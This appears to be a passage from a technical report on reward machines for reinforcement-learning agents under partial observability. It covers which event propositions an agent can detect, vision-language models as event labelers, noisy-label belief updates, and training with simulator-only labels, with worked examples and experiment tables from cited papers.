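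This is good evidence that the model can find the right concepts for a task, but not that an agent can detect them. The expert's list and the model's list could both contain `key_in_box` and match perfectly, even if the agent couldn't see inside the box. The translation could also hide the difference between what is true and what the agent can see, because a translator might well give "the drawer is open" and "the drawer is visibly open" the same formula.

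The comparison would be better evidence of detectability if someone had already audited the expert's list. If the observation determines the value of every expert proposition, it also determines the value of any formula built from them, so every correctly translated proposition would be readable from the observation too. The converse doesn't hold. At the start of the two-box task, "the key is in the red box or the blue box" is always true, although both of its parts are hidden. A designer who already has an audited expert list, however, has less need for a generated one.

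One rule in RM-VLM's prompt probably keeps out some propositions that refer to hidden state. The model may include only events and conditions that the task refers to directly, and must leave out preconditions and intermediate configurations. This would exclude `at_box_with_key` in the two-box task, but not a hidden fact that the task mentions, such as a cube being inside a drawer.

### Can a language model answer the questions?

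No published test seems to have a language model identify which events in a reward machine's vocabulary an agent can observe. The closest tests use images, stories and recorded trajectories, and none concerns reward machines.

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested whether vision-language models notice that an image doesn't contain the answer to a question. Each test kept a simulated room fixed and placed an object between the camera and a target. Once less than 5% of the target was visible, the correct answer to questions that depended on seeing it was "Cannot determine". The test has 240 rooms and 5,928 questions about hidden or partly hidden objects. As the target disappeared, the eight models, which included GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.0-Flash, chose "Cannot determine" only slightly more often, and the increase was inconsistent.

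A second part of the test used misleading camera angles instead of hidden objects. The stronger models could often pick the most informative of five views when asked to, but did much worse when they first had to decide whether they needed another view. If this carries over to reviews, a model may be better at naming the observation that would settle a proposition than at noticing that the current one doesn't. It therefore makes sense to always ask which observation would settle the proposition, even when the model considers the proposition readable.

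More careful prompting helped with the unanswerable questions but lowered accuracy on the answerable ones. Similarly, a strict review prompt would probably reject some readable propositions. That can still be reasonable, because a person can recheck the rejected ones. These results are only suggestive, since judging a single image is a different task from reasoning about every situation an agent could reach.

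Models have also made the opposite mistake. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an older test, language models found it harder to infer that a character looking at a transparent bag can see its contents. A reviewer with this weakness would reject a proposition about what is inside a glass-fronted cabinet. The reviewer also has to recognise when a hidden value can be inferred, and *CAPTURe* (2025) found that four vision-language models struggled to count objects in a partly covered pattern, which people find easy. Newer models may do better on both tests. *CogToM* (2026) includes questions about whether someone who has never opened a container knows what is in it, which could be adapted to agents and their sensors.

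Recorded data may help a model reviewer. In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), a language model received only sequences of actions and observations from small grid worlds, with the names of the observation classes removed. It worked out the structure of the observations in every environment, including that they were partial, but repeatedly mistook the agent's own marker for part of the scenery. The paper cautions that correctness was judged qualitatively.

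The closest result from work on reward machines comes from another part of RM-VLM. To estimate which propositions are likely to be true in each machine state, the model classifies each proposition as lasting or momentary and judges whether one action by the agent could change it. Its answers led to the same estimates as the experts' in 119 of 120 runs, and the one exception was due to a formatting error. This task resembles the review question about unseen changes, but the prompt supplied the physical rules of each environment and asked only about the agent's actions. A reviewer also has to consider unwritten rules and other actors.

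### A cube that must be in the drawer

One of RM-VLM's propositions looks just like `key_in_box`. In OGBench-Scene, the robot has to put a cube into a drawer, and the proposition "the cube is inside the drawer" stays true after the drawer closes and completely hides the cube. The vision-language model still labeled this proposition with 99.3% accuracy, 97.8% precision and 98.4% recall. Always answering "no" would have given 83.0% accuracy.

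The model can label whether the cube is in a closed drawer by looking at the rest of the image, because the prompt states that the cube is either on the floor or in the drawer, and that a cube that isn't visible is in the drawer. This works in OGBench-Scene because every other place the cube could be is in view. It doesn't work in the variant of Key In Box where the key may be in the next room, because the agent can't see that room.

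The inference relies on several facts about the environment:

- There is exactly one cube, and it is present in every episode.
- The image covers every place outside the drawer where the cube could be.
- Nothing except the drawer can hide the cube.

The last of these holds in the labeled images because they show the robot arm as transparent. Suppose an opaque arm hid the cube on 5% of the steps on which it was outside the drawer. The cube is inside on 17% of steps, so a detector that followed the rule perfectly would be right on those and wrong on $0.83 \times 0.05 \approx 4.2\%$ of all steps. Its precision would be

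$$\frac{0.17}{0.17 + 0.0415} \approx 80\%,$$

so one report in five would be false. Its accuracy would still be about 96%. The errors would also tend to occur at the worst time, since an arm is most likely to cover the cube while reaching for it, just before the event that the machine rewards.

Memory would correct many of these errors. Under the environment's rules, the cube can enter the drawer only while the drawer is open. If the cube disappears from view while the drawer is closed, a detector that stores the last few images can rule out the drawer as its location. If the drawer is open and an arm blocks the view, even the history may not show whether the cube is inside until the arm moves away.

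Adding a second drawer would permanently invalidate the rule. An agent that saw the cube go into one drawer would know where it was, but an agent that started with both drawers closed would face the two-box problem. The proposition's wording and the image of the first drawer would not change, but a reviewer who had written down "the cube has only one place to hide" would know that the verdict no longer applied.

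### Pickups in a first-person view

MiniWorld-Pickup is a three-dimensional room containing a box and a ball in each of three colours. The agent sees the room from its own position. The propositions describe events such as "the agent has just picked up a red object". Objects disappear from the room when the agent picks them up, but an image without the red box doesn't show whether the agent has picked it up, because the agent may have turned away.

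Parac and Ardon solved this by asking about a change between images. In the prompt's description of a pickup, the object is large and directly in front of the agent in one frame and gone in the next, although the camera hasn't moved. An object that leaves the view because the agent turned or walked away doesn't count. The model sees the whole episode and gives the frame at which each object disappeared. A program then moves each answer to the nearest pickup action within four frames.

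The resulting labels have a precision of 99.0% and a recall of 97.0%, averaged over the five propositions. Each proposition is true on only about 1% of steps, so the accuracy rounds to 100.0%.

The figures don't yet show that an agent could detect pickups as they happen, because the model could also use later frames. The prompt includes an instruction to count a pickup if the agent walks right up to an object that then never appears again. An agent can't apply this rule until the episode is over.

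Stronger evidence comes from the small network that Parac and Ardon trained on these labels. It receives only two consecutive frames and runs only when the agent performs the pickup action. Its precision is 99.1% and its recall is 98.8%, so two frames and the action are nearly always enough to predict the label.

The new wording leaves the task unchanged here, because objects disappear only when the agent picks them up. With a second agent in the room, "the red box has vanished" and "the agent has picked up the red box" would be different events. The detector would then be wrong if both agents reached for the same object and the second agent got it.

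### Ore that may not be gold

Sometimes no observation would settle whether a proposition is true. In the 2022 version of the mining task, where a robot must bring gold to a depot, Li and colleagues assume that the robot can't reliably tell gold from a less valuable mineral, and the episode ends when it visits the depot. If the layout of the ore varied between episodes, "the robot has dug up gold" would be a hidden-state proposition, and its value would stay hidden even after the robot dug.

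The robot can still improve its chances by digging in several squares before it goes to the depot. Suppose each promising square has a 50% chance of containing gold, independently of the others. The robot then has a 50% chance of having gold after digging in one square, 75% after two and about 94% after four. Digging again in the same square doesn't help, because either all of its ore is gold or none is. The robot therefore needs to remember where it has dug, even though it never finds out whether it has succeeded.

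Other cases from the same paper fall in between. The robot that doesn't know which chores are done can find out by entering the kitchen. The car that reverses through an intersection can observe the traffic light afterwards, but the colour may have changed by then. The reviewer should therefore state which observation would settle whether the proposition is true and when that observation is available.

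### How each remedy changes the task

The five common remedies for a proposition that fails the review are rewriting it as an event the agent observes, adding a step in which the agent looks, keeping memory, adding a sensor, and dropping the proposition. Most of these can change what the machine rewards.

Suppose a machine for the two-box task reads `key_in_red_box` at the first step and stores the value in its state. It deducts 0.2 if the agent opens the box that doesn't contain the key and gives a reward of 1 when the agent opens the door. The table shows the average undiscounted reward per episode for an agent that opens the boxes in random order until it finds the key and for an agent that always opens both.

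| Machine | Stops once it finds the key | Always opens both |
|---|---|---|
| original, with `key_in_red_box` | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| rewritten: deducts 0.2 when an opened box turns out to be empty | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| look-inside step: pays 0.1 for each box opened, no deduction | 1.15 | 1.2 |
| proposition dropped: pays only for the door | 1.0 | 1.0 |

**Rewriting.** In this task, the rewritten machine gives the same reward as the original in every episode. The agent loses 0.2 only when it opens the wrong box, and it then sees that the box is empty. The only difference is that the rewritten machine changes state later, when the agent can observe the reason.

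This isn't always so. In the variant with one box, where the key may also be in the next room, suppose the machine deducts 0.2 if the agent searches the next room while the key is in the box. The rewritten machine can make this deduction only if the agent has seen the key in the box. An agent that hasn't opened the box can therefore search the next room without risking the deduction, which the original machine would make in half of the episodes.

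The traffic light has the same loophole. If the rule becomes "don't drive through a light you have seen to be red", the car can avoid the penalty by reversing through the intersection. Li and colleagues describe how a car could learn this behaviour if its detector defaults to green, the more common colour, whenever the light is out of view. A better rewrite requires an observation instead of penalising one, so that the car may enter only if it has just seen a green light. This closes the loophole but also forbids reversing through the intersection when the light is green.

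**Adding a look-inside step.** Rewarding the agent for looking inside boxes can encourage it to open them unnecessarily. In the table, the agent that opens both boxes gets more reward than the one that stops when it has the key. The designer can avoid this by rewarding only the first box opened, or by requiring a look before the next transition without rewarding it. However, if the look is required, an agent in the one-box variant that has already found the key in the next room would have to go back and open an empty box before the machine could advance.

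Giving the agent memory recovers the original value of a history-readable proposition such as `door_open`, so the task stays the same. Memory doesn't help with `key_in_red_box` before the agent has opened a box, because the agent has nothing to remember yet.

Adding a sensor, such as a scale under each box, could show the agent which box holds the key. The agent can then go straight to that box and earn the full 1.0 under the original reward machine.

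Parac and Ardon compared a change of this kind with memory, but they measured progress estimates, not event detection. In GeoGrid, the agent had to reach a triangle and then a circle, and a vision-language model estimated its progress from shuffled images. They scored how well the estimates matched the true order of the steps, with 1 for perfect agreement. The score was only 0.54 with the normal images, because an image doesn't show whether the agent has already visited the triangle. It rose to 0.88 when the environment coloured visited objects yellow, and to 0.99 when a detector recorded the visit and the model judged each part of the episode separately. Memory worked at least as well as the altered images, and it didn't require an altered environment, which the paper notes would not be available at test time.

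**Dropping the proposition** does little harm in the two-box task. The agent needs the key to open the door, so the final reward still requires a successful search. The only change is that the agent no longer loses reward for opening the wrong box.

In the Mining example, if the designer dropped the proposition "the robot has dug up gold", the machine could reward only a visit to the depot, and a robot that went there empty-handed would receive the full reward. Rewriting the proposition as "the robot has dug in a promising square" is only slightly better, because the robot would get the same reward for pyrite as for gold. The designer has to either add a test that identifies the ore or keep the original proposition and train the robot to act under uncertainty.

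## Training runs with wrong event labels

A replay test measures how often a detector is wrong, but not how much its mistakes harm the agent. The harm depends on the reward machine, because a wrong label can leave the machine in the wrong state for later steps. A detector that misses an open door in one frame can still report it in the next, but a pickup lasts only one step, so a machine that needs a missed pickup label may never advance. A false report can also have a lasting effect, since no later label undoes a false `key_taken` in the key-and-door machine introduced at the beginning.

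In Parac and Ardon's Safety task in GeoGrid, the agent must go to a red, a blue and a green object, in that order, and avoid all triangles. One false "triangle" label puts the machine in its rejecting state for the rest of the episode. If the detector makes this mistake on 2% of steps, the machine wrongly rejects about a third of 20-step episodes, since $1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$.

### Adding noise on purpose

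Parac and Ardon's GeoGrid labels were nearly perfect, so they flipped each true label with a fixed probability, independently of the others. They trained agents on these noisy labels, tested them with the same noise, and judged success by the true machine state. Besides Safety, they used the Logic task, in which the agent has to visit all six objects, first the red ones, then the blue, then the green.

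The experiments compared direct tracking, which treats every label as correct, with an RM state belief, a probability distribution over the states the reward machine may be in. The table shows the share of episodes in which direct tracking had a wrong machine state, and the success rates of both methods, averaged over five training runs.

| Labels flipped | Logic: wrong state | Logic: direct | Logic: belief | Safety: wrong state | Safety: direct | Safety: belief |
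|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 0.98 | 0.99 | – | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 0.5% | 15% | 0.84 | 0.91 | 11% | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.79 | 37% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.52 | 64% | 0.42 | 0.79 |

With 2% of labels flipped, every detector is 98% accurate, but the machine state still goes wrong in almost half of the Logic episodes. This is about the rate expected if each episode contained 30 labels that would make the state wrong if flipped, since $1 - 0.98^{30} \approx 45\%$. With direct tracking, the success rate on Logic is close to or below the share of episodes without a wrong state, so a wrong state seems to have nearly always made the agent fail the task. On Safety, some agents must have succeeded despite a wrong state, at least at the two higher noise levels.

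The belief reduces the damage considerably, but in this test it was given the exact flip rate. In practice, someone has to estimate the rate from labeled trajectories, so Parac and Ardon repeated the Logic runs with wrong estimates. Assuming half the true rate did no harm. Assuming twice the true rate lowered success by only 0.02 when 2% of labels were flipped, but success fell to zero when 5% were flipped, because the belief became too spread out to learn from.

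### How the belief works

The update needs two inputs besides the machine itself. The label prior $P(L \mid u)$ is the probability of each true label $L$ when the machine is in state $u$. Each proposition also has a true-positive rate (the recall from the replay test) and a false-positive rate. At the start, all the probability is on $u_0$. Each time the detectors report a label $\tilde L$, the update goes through four steps:

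1. For each machine state $u$ and each possible true label $L$, take the current belief in $u$ and multiply it by the prior $P(L \mid u)$.
2. Multiply by $P(\tilde L \mid L)$, the probability that the detectors would report $\tilde L$ if $L$ were true. This is a product with one factor per proposition, taken from the true- and false-positive rates.
3. Add the result to the machine state to which $L$ leads from $u$.
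4. Divide all the totals by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

As a formula, the first three steps are

$$\hat u_t[u'] = \sum_{u} \tilde u_{t-1}[u] \sum_{L} P(L \mid u)\; \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, L) = u']\; P(\tilde L \mid L),$$

where $\tilde u_{t-1}$ is the previous belief and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the transition exists and 0 otherwise.

Parac and Ardon illustrate the update with a machine that accepts as soon as the agent reaches a red object. Six of GeoGrid's 64 cells contain an object with a colour and a shape, so the prior is 58/64 for an empty label and 1/64 for each object. They assume that the detectors have a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.05 for all five propositions. The agent is on an empty cell, but the detectors report only "red".

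| What the agent may be standing on | Prior | Probability of reporting only "red" | Product | Machine state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 58/64 | $0.05 \times 0.95^4$ | 0.0369 | start |
| a green or blue object | 4/64 | $0.05 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.95^2$ | 0.00003 | start |
| a red object | 2/64 | $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.95^3$ | 0.0024 | accepting |

After normalization, about 94% of the belief is still on the starting state. Direct tracking would have moved to the accepting state immediately. If the detectors had reported "red" and "circle" together, 84% of the belief would have moved to the accepting state.

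The belief on the accepting state is low mostly because the detectors reported no shape. If "red" were the only proposition, the same rates would put 37% of the belief on that state, because red objects are rare. In the full example the figure is 6%, because a real red object would also be a circle or a triangle, and the detectors would have had to miss that shape. Imperfect detectors are therefore easier to use with propositions that constrain each other than with a list of unrelated events.

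Parac and Ardon also compute the reward from the belief. For each machine state, they track how much reward the machine is expected to have given so far. They average this over the belief, and the agent receives the change in the average at each step. If reaching a red object gives a reward of 1, the lone "red" report gives about 0.06. Without discounting, these rewards add up to the expected total at the end of the episode, so the agent can't gain extra reward by making the belief swing back and forth.

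### Errors that repeat

The update treats errors at different steps as independent. This was true of the injected noise, but a real detector tends to make the same mistake on the same image. Suppose the agent stands for ten steps on a cell that the detector misreads as "red" alone, and that the label prior is the same in the machine's next state. Each report moves some belief away from the starting state, whose share falls from 94% after the first report to about 53% after the tenth, although the later reports contain no new information.

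Li and colleagues had described this problem in 2024, in the work that introduced their framework for reward machines with uncertain labels. They compared three ways of estimating the machine state:

- *Naive* is direct tracking.
- *Independent belief updating* (IBU) takes a probability for each possible label and moves the belief accordingly, as if each step were a fresh draw.
- *Temporal dependency modelling* (TDM) uses a model that predicts the machine state directly from the whole history, so it can learn which labels depend on each other.

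The detectors were neural networks, except in the small mining task. Li and colleagues trained them on 2,000 episodes of random behaviour per environment, which came to 103,000 interactions in Traffic Light and 397,000 in Kitchen. They then trained agents with each method eight times per environment. The reward came from the true labels during training, so wrong labels affected only the agent's estimate of the machine state. In Traffic Light and Kitchen, they also kept training the detectors on the agent's own episodes, which rules out a shortage of data or unfamiliar behaviour as the main source of error.

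| Environment | Naive | IBU | TDM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Mining | digs up pyrite and goes straight to the depot | digs in the same cell again and again | digs in several cells |
| Traffic Light | reverses through the intersection, even on red | waits for green | waits for green |
| Kitchen | enters and does the chores | wanders around outside | enters and does the chores |
| Colour Matching | learns an effective policy | learns an effective policy | learns an effective policy |

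TDM learned about as fast as an agent given the true labels, and reached a similar final reward in all four environments. An agent with memory but no reward machine made little progress in any of them. So even an uncertain machine state was useful, as long as the estimate accounted for the repeated errors.

If the digging robot gives a cell a 30% chance of containing gold, IBU puts the probability of having gold at 30% after one dig there, 51% after two and 83% after five. The correct value stays at 30%. In the kitchen example, each chore is already done with probability 1/3, and IBU counts this chance again at every step the robot spends outside. After ten steps, it gives a probability of about 95% that all three chores are done, so the robot has no reason to go in. The correct probability is 1 in 27.

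Li and colleagues also prove that better detectors can't fix this. They call a method consistent if, with an ideal detector model, it gives the correct probability of each machine state for every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent observes the full state, but only TDM is always consistent in a POMDP. Their counterexample for IBU modifies their two-state environment, where the state never changes and the only proposition is true in $s^{(0)}$ and false in $s^{(1)}$. In the modified version, the agent learns the state with probability ½ at each step, and the machine leaves its starting state as soon as the proposition is true.

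If the first observation reveals nothing, half of the belief should move to the second machine state. If the next observation reveals $s^{(1)}$, the proposition was never true, so all of the belief should return to the starting state. IBU can't do this because the machine has no transition back.

The update in RM-VLM has two advantages over IBU. It can sometimes return belief to an earlier state: if a proposition is always true in the second machine state under the label prior, a report that it is false counts as evidence against that state. The prior also accounts for how rare events are. Parac and Ardon also ran IBU in their noise experiment, with a flat prior, and on Logic it failed in every episode once 2% of labels were flipped. With a flat prior, every step on which "red" isn't reported still leaves a 2% probability that the agent was on a red object. Over 50 such steps, the probability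 that it was on one at least once reaches 64%. With GeoGrid's actual base rate of two red objects in 64 cells, that probability is about 3%.

A label prior that depends only on the machine state can't represent a fixed hidden fact, such as the contents of a closed box. Suppose a machine leaves its starting state if `key_in_box` is true, the prior is 50%, and the detector always answers "true". The detector's true- and false-positive rates are both 100%, so its reports carry no information, and the belief should stay at 50% until the agent opens the box. But half of the remaining belief leaves the starting state at every step, so after ten steps the belief that the machine has moved is 99.9%. A designer can prevent this by adding a machine state for "the key wasn't there at the first step", with a prior of zero for finding it there later, but somebody has to notice that the proposition refers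 to hidden state.

TDM avoids the problem by learning the dependence from data, but its training data must include the true machine states. The model also works for only one machine, so a new task requires a new model. Li and colleagues warn that it may be inaccurate for machine transitions that rarely occur in the data.

Li and colleagues also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as the detector in Traffic Light, without training it on the task. They showed it rendered images and asked for the colour of the agent's cell. With its labels, Naive and IBU estimated the machine state in recorded episodes almost as well as with the trained detector. This shows that GPT-4o can read the light when it is visible, but it has the same blind spot when the car reverses. They didn't train an agent with it.

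### A robot with unreliable labels

In OGBench-Scene, the robot-arm environment, the label errors come from a real vision-language model. Parac and Ardon trained agents there offline, on a fixed set of recordings, and computed the reward from the model's labels. The columns show success rates for copying the recorded behaviour, for implicit Q-learning with three kinds of labels, and for flow Q-learning with the belief.

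| Task | Copying | Direct tracking | Belief | True labels | Belief, other algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open (drawer and window) | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Close+Lock (both) | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Cube-in-Drawer | 0.04 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Cube+Window | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The result for Open is surprising because the window detector was less accurate than always answering "no", and more than half of its reports were false. The agent must have learned the task mostly from something other than those reports.

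There are two likely explanations. An agent that only copies the recordings completes the task 60% of the time, so even a poor reward signal may have been enough to improve on that. The machine also has extra states for whether the drawer and window are unlocked, which the vision-language model detects very well, so a false "window open" can't complete the task while the window is locked. Parac and Ardon don't test these explanations separately.

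In this environment, direct tracking used simpler machines without the extra states, which may partly explain its lower scores on three of the four tasks. The noise experiment in GeoGrid doesn't have this problem because all methods used the same machines. On Open, direct tracking did no better than copying. With that many false reports, the machine probably gave its reward early whatever the robot did, leaving an offline learner little to learn from except the recordings.

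For Close+Lock, the robot has to close the open drawer and window and then lock both. Parac and Ardon attribute the first algorithm's low success rate of 0.53 to the labels, since this is the only task that requires detecting a closed drawer and window. Training with true labels raised the rate to 0.97, which supports their explanation. But flow Q-learning reached 0.92 with the same unreliable labels. A researcher who ran only the first algorithm might therefore have removed the drawer and window propositions from the vocabulary, while flow Q-learning alone might never have revealed a problem. Flow Q-learning did worse on both cube tasks, so it isn't better in general. Scores also vary between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18 over five runs for the first algorithm on Close+Lock.

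Parac and Ardon also used true success rates to choose which version of the agent to evaluate. They tested the agent 50 times during each training run, kept the version with the highest success rate, and then measured that version on 200 new episodes. This is a reasonable way to compare methods, but it requires trusted information about success. A designer without that information might keep a version that scores well only according to the faulty detector.

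Experts wrote the propositions, machines and label priors for all of these runs. Parac and Ardon tested the language model's own versions separately, without training agents on them. The runs therefore show how agents perform when a model unreliably detects events that people chose, but they don't test generated vocabularies end to end. A generated vocabulary could also include events that no detector can recognize, or a generated machine could use events at the wrong moment.

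### Learning the machine from noisy labels

So far, the machine was correct and only the labels were wrong. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), the agent has to learn the machine as well. The paper's method, PROB-IRM, uses Bayes' rule to turn the reading from each proposition's sensor into a probability that the event happened. From these probabilities it draws several possible label sequences for each episode. A logic-based learning program then searches for a short machine that correctly classifies most of the sequences as successes, failures or unfinished episodes. When the machine no longer fits new episodes well, PROB-IRM learns another one, and the agent starts learning its policy again.

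Parać and colleagues tested this in the office gridworld with three tasks, one of which was to fetch coffee and take it to the office. A noisy sensor's report was correct with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. When only the first event of a task was noisy, agents often did as well as agents with a handwritten machine, and in a similar number of episodes. The exceptions were the noisiest version of a task with coffee and mail, and the two noisier versions of a task with four locations to visit in order.

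With noise on all the sensors that matter for the coffee task, the runs at 0.5 didn't finish within 24 hours. Parać and colleagues consider 0.75 a soft limit. Extra rewards for progress through the machine, weighted by the belief, helped more as the noise increased. They also helped expose wrong machines, because an agent that follows a wrong machine soon produces episodes that contradict it.

Parać and colleagues also tried a simpler method, which counts an event as true if its probability exceeds a threshold. With reports that were correct 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well and a threshold of 0.9 failed completely, because no report could reach it. They say the 0.7 threshold worked because it identifies every proposition correctly. But at that noise level, one report in five should be false and would also pass the threshold. The simulated sensors may therefore have made fewer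 false reports than the 80% figure implies.

The journal successor, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (October 2026), uses neural networks instead of the tables in which the earlier agents stored their estimates, so the method also works in continuous environments. Because a program that tolerates noise may treat a rare but valid sequence as an error, the new version also generates extra examples from the machine it already has. Across several noise settings, its agents performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines and better than a recurrent network without a machine.

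An example in the successor shows that detecting rare events requires a very accurate sensor. Two of the 108 cells in the office gridworld have a coffee machine. If the sensor is right 99% of the time both when the agent is at a coffee machine and when it isn't, a report of coffee has only a 65% chance of being correct. For the office itself, which occupies one cell, the same calculation gives 48%.

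Both versions assume that the agent knows for certain whether an episode has succeeded, failed or is still going, for example because a person supervises it. This gives the learner trusted information about the task even when every event label is doubtful. It might also help an audit, because a proposition whose labels are pure noise doesn't help to predict the outcome, so a program designed to favor short machines would tend to leave it out. A proposition's absence would be only weak evidence that its labels are noise, because the program would also leave out an event that is easy to detect but irrelevant.

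In other environments, the agent doesn't know the correct labels at first but can infer them by exploring. Li and colleagues count *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies in Environments with Partially Known Semantics* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) among the methods for such cases. For example, the agent may not know at first which rooms contain a coffee machine, but the machines don't move, so it can combine readings from several visits. Suppose a sensor is right 80% of the time and a room is equally likely to have a coffee machine or not. Three positive readings raise the probability that the room has one to 98.5% if their errors are independent. If the sensor mistakes a particular printer for a coffee machine every time, the second and third readings add no information.

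Li and colleagues mention that when there are few states, such methods simply update the belief only on the first visit to each place. They used this rule themselves in the mining task, where it stops the robot from gaining confidence by digging in the same cell again. The rule doesn't scale to images or continuous positions, where the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state.

### Reading success and failure

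An agent can succeed with a bad detector because the detector's errors happen to encourage useful behavior. In Kitchen, the naive robot assumes from outside that no chore is done. This is wrong in about 70% of episodes, but it sends the robot into the kitchen, where it can see what needs doing. If each chore were already done two times out of three, the best guess from outside would be that everything was done, and the robot would have much less reason to go in. Training could then fail, even though the robot could see as much as before.

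An agent may also learn to avoid situations where its detector is unreliable. The robot car in Colour Matching succeeded with all three methods, although only TDM estimated the machine state accurately on recordings of random driving. Li and colleagues believe that training let the agent make up for the errors, since the car can reduce uncertainty by driving closer to a pillar. If they are right, the errors would hurt performance in a task that required the car to stay near the distance at which a pillar counts as reached.

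Agents can also fail when their event labels are almost all correct. In MiniWorld-Pickup, the first-person environment where the detectors were nearly perfect, agents succeeded on the Safety task only 56% of the time, compared with 58% when they had true labels. Better detectors would hardly have helped, so the low success rate must be due to the learning algorithm, the recordings or the difficulty of the task.

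A second run with true labels is therefore the most useful control. If it also fails, the labels aren't the main problem. If it succeeds, wrong labels contributed to the first run's failure, but it remains unclear whether a better detector could have produced the right ones. In Close+Lock it probably could, because the images seem to show whether the drawer and window are closed. With a hidden-state proposition it couldn't, and the control run then overestimates how well the agent could do with a detector, because the machine state that the agent receives as input contains information that its observations lack.

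Recording the machine state at every step gives more detail than a success rate. In a simulator, one can run the machine on both the true labels and the detector's labels, find the first step where the states differ, and note which proposition caused the difference. If most disagreements start with one proposition, that proposition should go back to the collision search. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison on 100 recorded episodes per environment by measuring how much probability each method assigned to the true machine state. TDM was the most accurate in all four environments, including Colour Matching, where the difference did not show in the trained agents' success.

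## Training on event labels the agent cannot see

A designer who trains agents in a simulator could object that the whole audit is unnecessary, because it doesn't matter whether the agent can detect the events itself. The agent needs rewards only while it learns, and the simulator can compute them from its own state. After training, the designer can switch the reward machine off and the agent will keep acting as it has learned.

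Robotics offers some support for this. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (Vamplew and Foale, 2026) mentions robots that learned to fold clothes and open doors in rooms with extra equipment for computing the reward, such as motion capture and thermal cameras. The robots no longer needed this equipment once they had learned the task.

The argument doesn't hold if the policy takes the machine's state as an input, which is the usual way to use a reward machine. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, for example, defines a policy as a function of the environment state and all labels so far. Such an agent needs labels for as long as it acts. If the labels come from the simulator, the machine state can also give the policy information missing from the agent's observations.

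### A door around the corner

Suppose an agent stands at a lever that opens a door around a corner, ten steps away. Each pull takes one step and opens the door with probability ½. Once open, the door stays open. The agent can't see or hear the door from the lever. The reward machine moves from $u_0$ to $u_1$ on `door_opened`, and from $u_1$ to $u_2$ when the agent walks through, for a reward of 1. The agent does better if it earns this reward in fewer steps.

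`door_opened` is a hidden-state proposition here, because the history up to the first pull fits both an open and a closed door. An agent that gets the machine state from the simulator doesn't have this problem. It pulls until the state changes to $u_1$ and then walks, which takes 12 steps on average, two for pulling and ten for walking.

An agent without the machine state has to decide how many times to pull before it walks. If it pulls $n$ times, and returns to the lever whenever it finds the door closed, its expected number of steps $E_n$ satisfies

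$$E_n = n + 10 + 2^{-n}\,(10 + E_n).$$

The best choice is four pulls, which takes 15.6 steps on average. So the objection is right about the reward, because the agent can learn to do the task reliably, if a little more slowly, even when the simulator bases the reward on an event the agent can't see.

This holds even if the machine rewards the unseen event directly. The hidden label adds noise to the reward but does not make it wrong. With a reward of 0.1 for opening the door, the first pull earns 0.05 on average, the second 0.025 and the third 0.0125. *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Baisero and Amato, 2021) defines the reward from the agent's perspective as this kind of average over all states that fit the agent's history.

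The agent that learned with the simulator's machine state gets stuck when a detector that reads its images replaces the simulator labels. The detector can report an open door only when the door is in view. The agent can't see the door from the lever, so the machine stays in $u_0$, the state in which the agent has learned to pull. It therefore keeps pulling forever, even though the nearby door has probably been open since the first few steps.

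### What the policy receives

The table follows one episode in which the first pull fails, the second opens the door, and the agent then walks to it.

| Moment | Machine state from simulator | Machine state from observations | No machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| after the first pull | $u_0$ | $u_0$ | image only |
| after the second pull | $u_1$ | $u_0$ | image only |
| at the open door | $u_1$ | $u_1$ | image only |
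| through the door | $u_2$ | $u_2$ | image only |

The images after the two pulls are identical. Only the simulator's machine state differs between them, and it differs because the door has opened.

A belief over machine states would be more useful than the second column. It would assign $u_1$ a probability of 50% after one pull, 75% after two and 94% after four, which is all the agent can infer about the door from its history. But a policy trained on simulator labels has only received states given with certainty, so nobody knows how it would respond to a probability of 75%.

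Leaving the machine state out prevents the leak, but the agent must then use its own memory to count its pulls, which can be difficult. In Li and colleagues' experiments, agents with memory but no machine state made little progress.

If the observations or the history determine whether a proposition is true, the dispute mostly disappears. Simulator labels are then a convenience during training, because a good enough detector can supply the same values later. Li and colleagues rely on this to prove that true labels never change the optimal behaviour in an MDP. The labels there are a function of the history, so any policy that reads them has an equivalent that computes them from the history.

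### Hidden labels for the reward, estimates for the policy

The framework of Li and colleagues keeps the two uses of labels apart. A problem in it has four parts, $\langle \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{L}, \mathcal{M} \rangle$:

- $\mathcal{E}$ is a POMDP without a reward.
- $\mathcal{R}$ is the reward machine.
- $\mathcal{L}$ is the true labeling function, which reads state transitions and is hidden from the agent.
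- $\mathcal{M}$ is the abstraction model, which turns the history $h_t$ into features $z_t$, such as estimated labels.

A training step then works as follows:

1. The agent receives an observation, and $\mathcal{M}$ computes $z_t$ from the history.
2. An inference module turns the features so far into a belief $\tilde u_t$ over machine states.
3. The policy $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, \tilde u_t)$ chooses an action.
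4. The simulator labels the transition with $\mathcal{L}$, advances the true machine and returns the reward.
5. The learning algorithm updates the policy.

After training, only the first three steps remain, and none of them uses $\mathcal{L}$. Li and colleagues prove that the problem is equivalent to a POMDP whose states are pairs $(s, u)$ and whose observations are unchanged. The true machine state is therefore another hidden variable, like the door.

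The detectors in these experiments also learn from simulator labels, but once trained they take only the history as input. Li and colleagues leave training agents without true rewards to future work.

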